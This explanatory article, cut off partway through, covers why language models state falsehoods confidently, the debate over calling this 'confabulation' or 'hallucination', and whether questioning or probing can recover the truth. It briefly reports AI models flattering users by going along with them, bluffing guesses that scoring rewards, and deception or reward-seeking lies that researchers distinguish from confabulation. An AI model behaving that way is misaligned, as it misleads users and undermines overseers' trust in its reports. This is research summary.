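# Confabulation in language models: why some researchers prefer the word to "hallucination", and whether deeper probing can tell true claims from made-up ones

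## What is a language model doing when it states a falsehood with confidence?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a huge amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain an invented date, quotation, court case or birthplace, stated as confidently as the rest. Most people call this hallucination, a term for any false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Some researchers prefer confabulation, the medical word for a false memory that a patient reports without intending to deceive. A related practical question is whether asking a model more questions or examining its internal workings can separate its true claims from its false ones, or even reveal the truth behind a false one.

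Falsehoods have become rarer in the newest models. Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had recorded a 4.2% hallucination rate for a then-unreleased Google model. That was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the test's questions correctly. The 45% condition matters because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate.

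### How a question turns into a city

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer runs it on real text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. The model picks up facts as a by-product of predicting text. If "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is", training raises the probability of "Paris" there. Researchers call information stored in the weights parametric knowledge, as opposed to information that a user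 supplies in the prompt or that the model finds by searching.

Suppose a user asks where Edith Halvorsen was born. She is an imaginary bridge engineer who worked in Minnesota; the true answer is Duluth, and a single obituary gives it. The model cannot look anything up, which makes this a closed-book question. The answer begins "Edith Halvorsen was born in", since accounts of people's lives tend to begin so. For the next token the weights supply a good deal of relevant pattern: a place name belongs here, probably an American one, and a Scandinavian surname with a career in Minnesota points to the upper Midwest. The model might give Minneapolis a probability of 30%, St. Paul 12%, Chicago 8% and Duluth 5%, and scatter the rest over hundreds of other towns. (The numbers are made up, but the shape is typical of a question with a weakly supported answer.)

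The software now selects one of the candidates, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the selection favours the most probable candidate. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and Minneapolis comes out in about three runs out of ten. At T = 0.5 its lead over Duluth grows from 6:1 to 36:1. Close to zero, Minneapolis comes out every time, so a low temperature makes the answer repeatable but, in this case, still wrong.

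Once the software has picked Minneapolis, the user can't see that the model gave it a probability of 30%. The user reads "Edith Halvorsen was born in Minneapolis", which has the same form as "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm", although the model may have given Ulm 99%. The confident tone also comes from next-word prediction. Obituaries and encyclopedias state birthplaces flatly and seldom say that the writer is unsure, so a flat statement is the likely continuation whether or not the weights encode the fact. Every later token also depends on the city already in the text, so the model may well go on to name a Minneapolis high school.

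Real cases look much the same. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

### Where the wrong city comes from

"Minneapolis" can have several quite different histories, and the prospects of getting from it to "Duluth" depend on which one is the case.

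If the obituary was never in the training data, the weights contain nothing about Halvorsen's birth, and no amount of questioning or inspection will recover Duluth from them. At most, an investigator might find a sign that the answer was a guess.

Alternatively, the obituary may have appeared in the training data only once, so the model learned little from it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) matched quiz questions to the training documents that mention the same entities and found that accuracy rose with the number of such documents. The paper describes this relationship as causal as well as correlational. Frequency doesn't fully explain the errors, though. Models have been notorious for inventing book and article references, even though real references usually appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models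 for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

A third possibility is that the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the original passage up to the missing name, supplied the name in more than half of its gradable attempts. They then asked four questions about each fact without the passage, two of them in reverse (from the answer back to the subject), and required a majority of right answers on every one. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer immediately. The test is strict, since failing one question out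 of four counts as a failure, and Wikipedia facts are better known than most. Still, rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it recalled 63.3% of those stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. In newer models, much of what earlier work attributed to missing knowledge may be a problem with retrieval.

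Generating intermediate text before answering, known as reasoning or thinking, let the reasoning models tested recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. However, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that when a model invents facts in that text, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

The model may also have learned a popular error. If a much-copied web page wrongly gives Halvorsen's birthplace as Minneapolis, pretraining will raise that city's probability just as it would if the claim were true. The model will then give the same answer from one run to the next, and may assign it a probability of 90%. Later training removes some such errors, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it can hardly correct every mistaken biography.

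Finally, a model may output a claim that it has grounds to treat as false. For example, it may correctly answer Duluth when the question is neutral, but Minneapolis when the user insists on Minneapolis. This failure has little to do with memory, since the model can readily produce the right answer. According to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on a Stanford study, the newest models almost never make up references but are more likely than earlier ones to go along with users.

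### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and his co-authors give two reasons why the model names a city at all, one from pretraining and one from how developers score models afterwards.

A language model can be calibrated and still state falsehoods. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Likewise, a language model is calibrated if about 30% of the claims it rates at 30% are true. Pretraining pushes models towards a weak form of calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could improve its predictions by rescaling them. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated, and a date sampled from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

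Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by using the model as a judge. Mix real statements half and half with random errors, and let the model's probability for each statement decide, by a fixed cut-off, whether it counts as valid. Then

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgement) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration at that cut-off. For a birthday the middle term is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates. A model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones must therefore produce invalid ones. The inequality runs one way only. Good judgement does not guarantee good answers, which leaves open the possibility that a model judges better than it generates.

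For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the argument gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already tied the error rate to facts that occur once, and the 2025 paper extends the result to models that receive questions and may abstain. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of a sample made up of things seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. The share of facts that occur once therefore indicates how many facts never occurred, and the model can only guess at those. This does not mean that models forget what they have met only once. The full bound subtracts small corrections. With a billion training examples, they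 come to about one percentage point for birthdays, so 20% becomes 19%, less any miscalibration.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share that occurred only once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the proportion of false statements rose from about zero to about 50%. Because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it, a rate below the once-only share is expected. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them, cut hallucination by up to 40%.

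However, the theory's original framework defines truth in a peculiar way. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents can contain. This definition counts a popular error as a fact and a true statement that never appears in that source as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids counting errors as facts by assuming error-free training data, so its bound covers guesses but not copied mistakes.

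After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, which could in principle teach them to abstain. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, "Minneapolis" has an expected score of 0.3 points, based on the model's own probabilities, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining would score higher. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, it makes sense to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three.

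In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues show how this affects a ranking. They ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning scoring and then telling the models that only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Told how answers score? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
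| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini is more accurate but gives more than three times as many false answers. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered most of the remaining questions, but only about one in eleven of those answers was right. So it was more likely to abstain when its answer would have been false, although more than half of the answers it chose to give were false too.

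It is harder to establish how much of the guessing comes from the scoring, because nobody in these studies trained a model under different scoring and compared the results. Telling a model the penalty for errors is not enough by itself to stop the guessing. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four leading models in the 2026 test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored below zero, worse than if they had answered nothing.

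### Two ways to probe a model

Researchers use "probing" to mean two things. One is questioning the model by repeating a question, rewording it, or asking how sure the model is, which anyone with access to a chatbot can do. The other is reading the model's internal states while it runs, which requires access to the weights. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier work had found signals of accuracy with both methods.

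A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, called a hidden state. Hidden states carry the information the model has computed about the text so far. Anthropic's researchers have traced circuits in one model that hold back an answer unless a name is familiar. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from hidden states. To build one for correctness, a researcher asks the model thousands of questions with known answers, records the hidden states, labels each answer right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict the label. The researcher then tests the classifier on new questions. Even if it does well, it may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with correctness, such as how famous the person in the question is.

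The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. For example, 100 false claims and 100 true ones make 10,000 pairs, and if the false claim gets the higher score in 8,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC differs from calibration, which in most of the work on questioning means how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that attaches "70% sure" to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for true and false answers. Even a perfect detector would only mark Minneapolis as false, without supplying the correct answer, Duluth.

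## Why do some researchers say "confabulation", and do they all mean the same thing?

"Hallucination" and "confabulation" both come from medicine. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice that a person hears in an empty room. A confabulation is a false memory that a person sincerely reports. For example, a patient who has spent weeks in hospital might tell a visitor that he chaired a meeting that morning. Such stories often sound reasonable.

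N. Berlyne's *Confabulation*, a 1972 paper that researchers on language models still cite, tied the symptom to amnesia with a physical cause in a patient who is otherwise clear-headed. The textbook case is Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, but confabulation also occurs in dementia and after some strokes and head injuries. Clinicians call it provoked when a patient who can't remember the answer to a question gives a false memory instead of saying "I don't know". Spontaneous confabulation, which is rarer, happens without a question, and some patients act on it, for example by getting up to leave for a job they no longer have.

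A chatbot that names Minneapolis when a user asks where Edith Halvorsen was born looks like the provoked type. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) draws this parallel for prompts that refer a model to a section of text that doesn't exist, which the model then treats as real. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the same procedure with people, who had to answer questions without knowing the answers. Their answers read much like chatbot errors. One answer about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, used correct financial vocabulary to describe a made-up flat 15% withdrawal tax and made-up compulsory withdrawals from the age of 65. Unlike patients who confabulate, however, these people presumably knew that they were guessing.

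### How both words reached chatbots

In computer vision, "hallucination" used to mean something useful. From about 2000, researchers applied the word to programs that sharpen a blurred face by adding plausible detail missing from the original pixels. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, mention a later practice of using "hallucinated" material as training data.

Researchers who worked on automatic summaries and translation adopted "hallucination" as the name for a fault. The standard definition of that period, given in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), is output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A summary that added a casualty figure missing from the news article would count, even if the figure were correct. The survey defends the metaphor because a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated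 text likewise looks fluent and well grounded, though this comparison puts the reader, rather than the model, in the place of the person hallucinating.

Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source, the word "hallucination" spread to false statements in general. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an August 2023 report on a radiology news site, repeats a claim that the journalist Kevin Roose introduced this usage that February, but the survey shows that specialists were already using the word. They have never agreed on its meaning. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review by Maleki and colleagues, searched fourteen databases and found no consistent definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident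 or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination apart from openly expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

The word "confabulation" appeared in work on neural networks well before its recent popularity. In the 1990s the inventor Stephen Thaler used it for a stable pattern of activity in a network that matches nothing the network has learned, and he built systems that used such patterns to produce new designs. In 2005 Robert Hecht-Nielsen used it for a proposed mechanism by which the brain picks the most likely conclusion in a given context, and a confabulation in this sense could be true.

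*Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (2025) still uses the word in Thaler's sense. It studies a simple type of network in which only the output layer is trained. The network learns to reproduce how a system moves over time. Sometimes its reconstruction strays from the correct path for a while, which the paper compares to a momentary confabulation. At other times the network settles into a pattern of movement it wasn't trained to produce, which the paper calls a complete confabulation.

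Journalists and scientists proposed the word for chatbots in the spring of 2023. On 6 April, Benj Edwards argued for it in the technology magazine *Ars Technica*. The same day, Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) called it a more apt psychiatric term than "hallucination", though the article preferred "bullshitting" to both. In November, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made the fullest medical case for it in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists confabulation among twelve risks in its Generative AI Profile (July 2024), and uses the word for confidently stated false content of any origin. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, also recommends the term and distinguishes "ordinary" from "delusional" confabulation.

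### The case for the word, and the replies

The most common argument for "confabulation" is that a language model has no senses. It receives and produces text, so it cannot perceive something that isn't there. Vannacci argues that "hallucination" locates the error in the wrong domain. Few people dispute this for chatbots. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribe words from silence or background noise. Such programs process a sound signal and can misinterpret it, although they do not hear anything.

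Smith and colleagues go further and say that "confabulation" implies no consciousness or subjective experience. This is harder to accept, because their own definition requires that the speaker does not recognise the details as false, and de Boer and colleagues add that people who confabulate typically believe their memories are accurate. Although "confabulation", unlike "hallucination", does not imply sensory perception, it still seems to require a speaker who believes what they say, which a machine without experience can hardly do.

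Doctors have also objected that "hallucination" is stigmatising. In a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023, which AuntMinnie reported, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton wrote that "confabulation" would avoid "further stigmatization of both AI and persons who experience hallucinations". The internist Teva Brender, whose article Thornton was criticising, agreed that people should abandon "hallucination" for this reason. But confabulation is also a symptom, chiefly of dementia and brain damage, and it isn't obvious why using that word would be kinder to patients. It may attract less notice because fewer people know it. Undark also notes that both terms refer to a malfunction in medicine. A model that names Minneapolis for Halvorsen isn't malfunctioning, since it produces its right answers in the same way.

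Another reason to prefer "confabulation" is that it implies no intent to deceive, whereas a reader who hears that a chatbot "makes things up" may well imagine that it is lying. Brender replied that defining an error as a false memory produced without intent still treats the machine as something that might have had intentions, which raises "the troublesome question of sentience". Smith and colleagues anticipated this objection and said they did not wish to suggest human traits, but other people may still understand the word that way.

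"Fabrication" is the main alternative. After ChatGPT gave him made-up references, the psychiatrist Robin Emsley argued in a 2023 editorial for the term "fabrications and falsifications". (Sui and colleagues cite the same editorial in support of "confabulation".) An article in *Psychiatric News*, summarised by KevinMD (2025), also favours "fabrications", arguing that "hallucinations" trivialises psychiatric patients' experiences. *AI Hallucinations* suggests "fact fabrication" as a term without negative connotations. However, fabrication is a standard category of research misconduct, so the word brings back the suggestion of intent even though it avoids the stigma of illness.

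Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". They do not report the share for "confabulation", so the figure shows little about how far behind the alternatives were.

United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* argues that "hallucination" excuses developers by presenting a predictable failure of a technical design as a charming human quirk. It suggests "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" or "factual inconsistency" instead. But "confabulation" is also a medical metaphor, so if such metaphors excuse developers, it excuses them about as much as "hallucination" does.

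The argument most relevant to how models work is that confabulation fills a gap. Edwards wrote that when ChatGPT's data set lacks the information needed, the model fills in the blanks with plausible-sounding words. This is a fair description of what happens when a model invents an obituary that was not in its training data. It fits poorly when a model repeats a common misconception, because the model has learned a specific false claim. De Boer and colleagues therefore say that a model misled by its training data is "simply misinformed" and does not confabulate.

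Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, so the gap also isn't always where Edwards put it. Failed recall is still a kind of gap, and the medical analogy fits this case better than its advocates claim, because some clinical theories trace confabulation to faulty retrieval and a failure to check what is retrieved, without requiring that the memory be lost.

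Finally, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers "confabulation" because people do it too. In his view, human memory puts together a plausible account, which is sometimes wrong, rather than playing back a recording. Psychology supports the comparison. De Boer and colleagues mention eyewitnesses who "remembered" broken glass after an interviewer had asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. A chatbot's errors would then be a normal result of reconstructing from memory.

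This makes the errors less mysterious, but it doesn't show that the two processes are alike. De Boer and colleagues, who pursue the parallel further than most, say the similarity is mainly in observable behaviour and the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. A patient has a personal past, but illness has damaged their ability to monitor what comes to mind. A language model generates text from statistical patterns and has no personal past to misremember.

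### Does any word for a mental failing fit?

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all the psychological terms. They use a theory in which a metaphor explains an unfamiliar thing by matching its parts to those of a familiar one. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, their parts can't be matched in a workable way, or the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

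Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails for three reasons: its definitions vary, chatbots have no conscious perception, and hallucinating is a kind of perceiving, whereas producing language is a kind of action. In their view, "confabulation" is little better. Philosophers and psychologists have applied it to dementia patients, young children, hypnotised adults and healthy volunteers who explain their own choices, so its meaning is now vague. It could be narrowed to false memories of one's own past, but then it wouldn't fit chatbots, which have no past to misremember. They add that human confabulation helps people make sense of events that matter to them, and they see no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

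The point about a personal past has some clinical support, since Korsakoff's patients confabulate more about their own lives than about general knowledge, whereas the typical chatbot error concerns a public fact. However, *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes models that told users about invented pets, a working-class childhood or a recent breakup. It calls this "self-confabulation" and reports a rate of 0.22 even with a plain assistant prompt. Of all chatbot errors, these are the closest in content to what a Korsakoff's patient might say. The paper counts them all as false for the same reason that Pantsar and Fabry give, which is that the model has no personal past to describe.

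The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed a different word in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They follow Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which shows this indifference without any attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. Pantsar and Fabry object that a speaker can be indifferent to truth only if it has an agenda in which truth could have mattered. Hicks and his colleagues also consider "hard" bullshit, which does require an intention to mislead, because they think users can usefully describe ChatGPT as having intentions. Pantsar and Fabry reply that describing a machine as if it had intentions does not give it any.

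Indifference to truth describes pretraining quite well, but it fits the finished model less well because that model has also had some training for accuracy.

Pantsar and Fabry prefer "incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong", and ask what would be lost by using these words instead. A newspaper report would probably lose very little, but researchers would lose a way to distinguish an invented birthday from an arithmetic mistake, an outdated fact or a copied misconception. These errors have different causes and may need different remedies. Descriptive phrases could draw the same distinction, so researchers don't need the word "confabulation" for it. But the argument against the metaphor does not apply to a definition that specifies exactly what to count.

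The words also have different implications for whether anyone can recover the truth behind a false answer. A liar knows the truth, so cross-examination might bring it out. A bullshitter may or may not know it. Someone who confabulates cannot readily recall it, and clinical theories disagree about whether it is still in memory. These associations are no substitute for tests on models, but they make it easy to draw a conclusion from the name alone.

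### Confabulation as storytelling

Sui and colleagues prefer "confabulation" because they think the behavior it describes has benefits. They define it as a narrative impulse, a tendency to arrange the available information into a coherent story even when there is too little information to do so truthfully. They argue that people make sense of the world in this way, and that removing the tendency altogether might damage a model's ability to communicate.

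For evidence, they trained a classifier to estimate how likely a text is to be a story, and applied it to three sets of conversational replies that others had labelled for hallucination.

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Average story score, hallucinated | Average story score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
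| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies score higher in every row, but the largest difference comes from FaithDial, where people wrote all the replies. In HaluEval, the only collection whose false replies all come from a modern chatbot, the difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the top quarter of truthful replies starts at a higher score than the top quarter of false ones. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent. That relationship is statistically significant, as expected with 65,287 replies, but its measure of fit is 0.004, where zero means no explanatory power. The results suggest that people tell stories when they go beyond their sources, but offer much less support for the same claim about language models.

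A later paper, *Critical Confabulation*, applies the idea to history. Archives often omit people whom their society thought unimportant. The paper asks models to supply a missing event in a person's timeline, within the limits of the surviving evidence. Everyone in such work knows that the event is a conjecture, but a user who asks for Halvorsen's birthplace gets no warning that the answer may be one.

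### Four technical definitions

Researchers who test models need a criterion they can apply to an actual answer. Four groups have each proposed one for "confabulation", and the criteria pick out different errors.

Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. Their example is sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. When asked repeatedly what the drug targets, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, which is wrong. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, lies that a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of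 reasoning. These have other causes, and they see no benefit in putting them all in one category.

Kim and colleagues require almost the reverse. They put a question to the model once and then again under a set of test conditions, which consist of rewordings that add no hints, different instructions and different sampling settings. The question then receives one of four labels:

- If the first answer is right, there is no hallucination.
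- If the first answer is wrong but at least one condition produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion".
- If no condition produces the right answer and the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is "expressed uncertainty", which they do not count as hallucination.
- If every answer is wrong and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? Many people say two, although they know that it was Noah. Kim and colleagues treat this as the standard example of an error that is *not* a confabulation, because the right knowledge is available and a different wording may bring it out. But De Boer and colleagues use the same question as an example of confabulation.

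Their labels depend on how many rewordings the investigator tries. Another rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how many answers the model cannot produce. The labels also depend on whether the model is invited to abstain. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited "I don't know", the share of confabulations among the wrong answers fell from 36% to 4%.

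Luck can also change a label. Suppose a model has only a vague idea about Halvorsen and gives Duluth with a probability of 5% at each attempt. In ten independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of giving Duluth at least once, and one success is enough for the error to be labelled a semantic illusion. On a yes-or-no question, ten random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. Kim and colleagues recommend a low temperature for labelling, which removes most of the luck in sampling, but rewording the question can still change a weak guess.

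In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compare a model's output with the reading of a probe trained on its hidden states. They call it confabulation when the output is confident and the probe is not. For example, the model might put the probability that a statement is true at 95% while the probe puts it at 55%. They distinguish this from "deception", where the probe confidently contradicts the output, and from "heterogeneity", where the output and the probe do well on different questions. They found only a few instances of deception.

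*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) defines confabulation as fabricating facts about entities unknown to the model. Of the four definitions, this is the closest to the everyday idea of filling a gap. It depends on the subject of the question, so a false statement about a known entity such as Einstein would not count, even if the model's answers were inconsistent.

| Definition | A wrong answer is a confabulation if | What the investigator needs |
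|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | irrelevant details change the answer | repeated answers to one question |
| Kim and colleagues | no rewording, instruction or setting brings out the right answer or an admission of doubt | answers under many conditions |
| Liu and colleagues | the output is more confident than the probe | the hidden states and a trained probe |
| Ardoin and colleagues | the model has invented it about an unknown entity | a way to tell which entities the model knows |

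The groups using these definitions overlap. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, co-authored both the Farquhar and the Kim papers. Other papers blend the definitions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. This combines Ardoin's cause with Farquhar's symptom, but either can occur without the other. A model with no information about Halvorsen will still output Minneapolis every time if the temperature is close to zero, and a model whose training data often mentions sotorasib may alternate between two versions of the drug's target.

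### Three questions, ten answers each

Suppose a researcher asks a model three questions ten times each, varying the wording slightly, and every answer sounds confident.

Question A is where Halvorsen was born. The training data contained the much-copied web page with the wrong city, and the model answers Minneapolis all ten times. Question B is when an obscure person was born, and the model gives ten different birthdays, all wrong. Question C is what sotorasib targets. The model gives the correct answer, G12C, four times and answers G12D six times.

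| Definition | A: same wrong answer ten times | B: ten different wrong answers | C: four right, six wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, for the six wrong answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Depends on the probe | Depends on the probe | Depends on the probe |
| Ardoin and colleagues | Depends on whether the model knows Halvorsen | Depends on whether the model knows the person | Depends on whether the model knows the drug |

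Farquhar's and Kim's definitions agree about B but classify A and C in opposite ways. For Farquhar and colleagues, A is a consistent error from bad data, and C is a confabulation nearly identical to their own example. For Kim and colleagues, A is a confabulation because nothing brings out the right answer, even though the model has no gap here and has thoroughly learned the wrong city. C is a semantic illusion if the model's first answer was G12D. If its first answer was G12C, C is not a hallucination at all, despite the six errors that followed.

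The difference matters when someone claims that a method detects confabulations. Suppose a simple detector compares the ten answers to each question in pairs, 45 in all, and flags the question if more than a quarter of the pairs disagree. No pairs disagree in A, and all 45 disagree in B. In C, each of the four right answers disagrees with each of the six wrong ones, so 24 pairs, or 53%, disagree. The detector would flag B and C but not A.

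Suppose this detector is run on 100 questions that the model got wrong at the first attempt: 40 of type A, ten of type B and 50 of type C. By Farquhar's definition, 60 of the wrong answers are confabulations, and the detector catches all 60. By Kim's definition, 50 are confabulations, and it catches ten of them, or 20%. One paper could therefore report that repeated questioning exposes confabulations, while another, using the same answers and the same detector, could report that such methods miss most of them, and both would be correct.

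A user would have most reason to worry about A, and success on B and C doesn't protect against it. Someone who asks for Halvorsen's birthplace ten times and gets Minneapolis every time will probably find the answer more reliable. Whether they should depends on how often models are consistently wrong on questions of that kind. A detection rate for "confabulations" in Farquhar's sense doesn't measure this, because the definition excludes consistent errors.

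## What would it mean to recover the truth from a made-up answer?

Suppose a model has answered "Minneapolis", and someone tries to find the truth by asking it more questions or reading its hidden states. The recovery proposal is the claim that this kind of investigation can separate a model's true claims from its false ones, or uncover the truth behind a false one. The proposal has three versions, listed here from weakest to strongest. Flagging means marking a claim as probably false. Selecting means ranking the right answer above the wrong ones in a list of candidates. Eliciting means getting the model to state the right answer when nobody has supplied it.

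A detector might score each possible birthplace for Edith Halvorsen between 0 and 1. If it gives 0.1 to Minneapolis, the model's made-up answer, it flags that answer correctly. But it may also give 0.1 to St. Paul, Chicago and even Duluth, the correct answer, because it responds only to how little information the model has about Halvorsen. Flagging then succeeds, but selecting fails. A better detector might give Duluth 0.6 and the other three 0.1, so that selecting succeeds too, but only because somebody put Duluth on the list. Eliciting still fails if the model never outputs Duluth, however anyone words the question.

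An investigator could try to get round this by scoring all of the roughly 20,000 cities and towns in the United States. But if each wrong town had just a 1% chance of outscoring Duluth, about 200 would rank above it, so finding the right answer this way is much harder than picking it from a list of four.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. They measure knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. Here two right answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones made eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked three of the eight correctly, while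 a probe ranked all eight correctly. Yet in 1,000 attempts the model produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

The probe gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465, so a detector that flagged everything below 0.5 would have flagged it along with the wrong answers. Selecting an answer only requires the probe to score the right one highest for that question, whereas flagging requires a cut-off that works across questions, so a probe that selects well may not flag well.

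Eliciting can also recover a correct answer when a model's own report suggests it has none. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but claimed ignorance when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question.

### Where the idea comes from

Nobody has set out the recovery proposal in a canonical form. It draws on several papers, none of which defends all three versions.

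Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. If someone tampers with a camera, the footage can look fine while something terrible happens. The model may still represent the tampering internally, since this helps it predict the footage. They presented getting the model to report such facts as an open problem.

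*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own proposed answers were right. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, but this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task. Both results concern flagging answers that are likely to be wrong.

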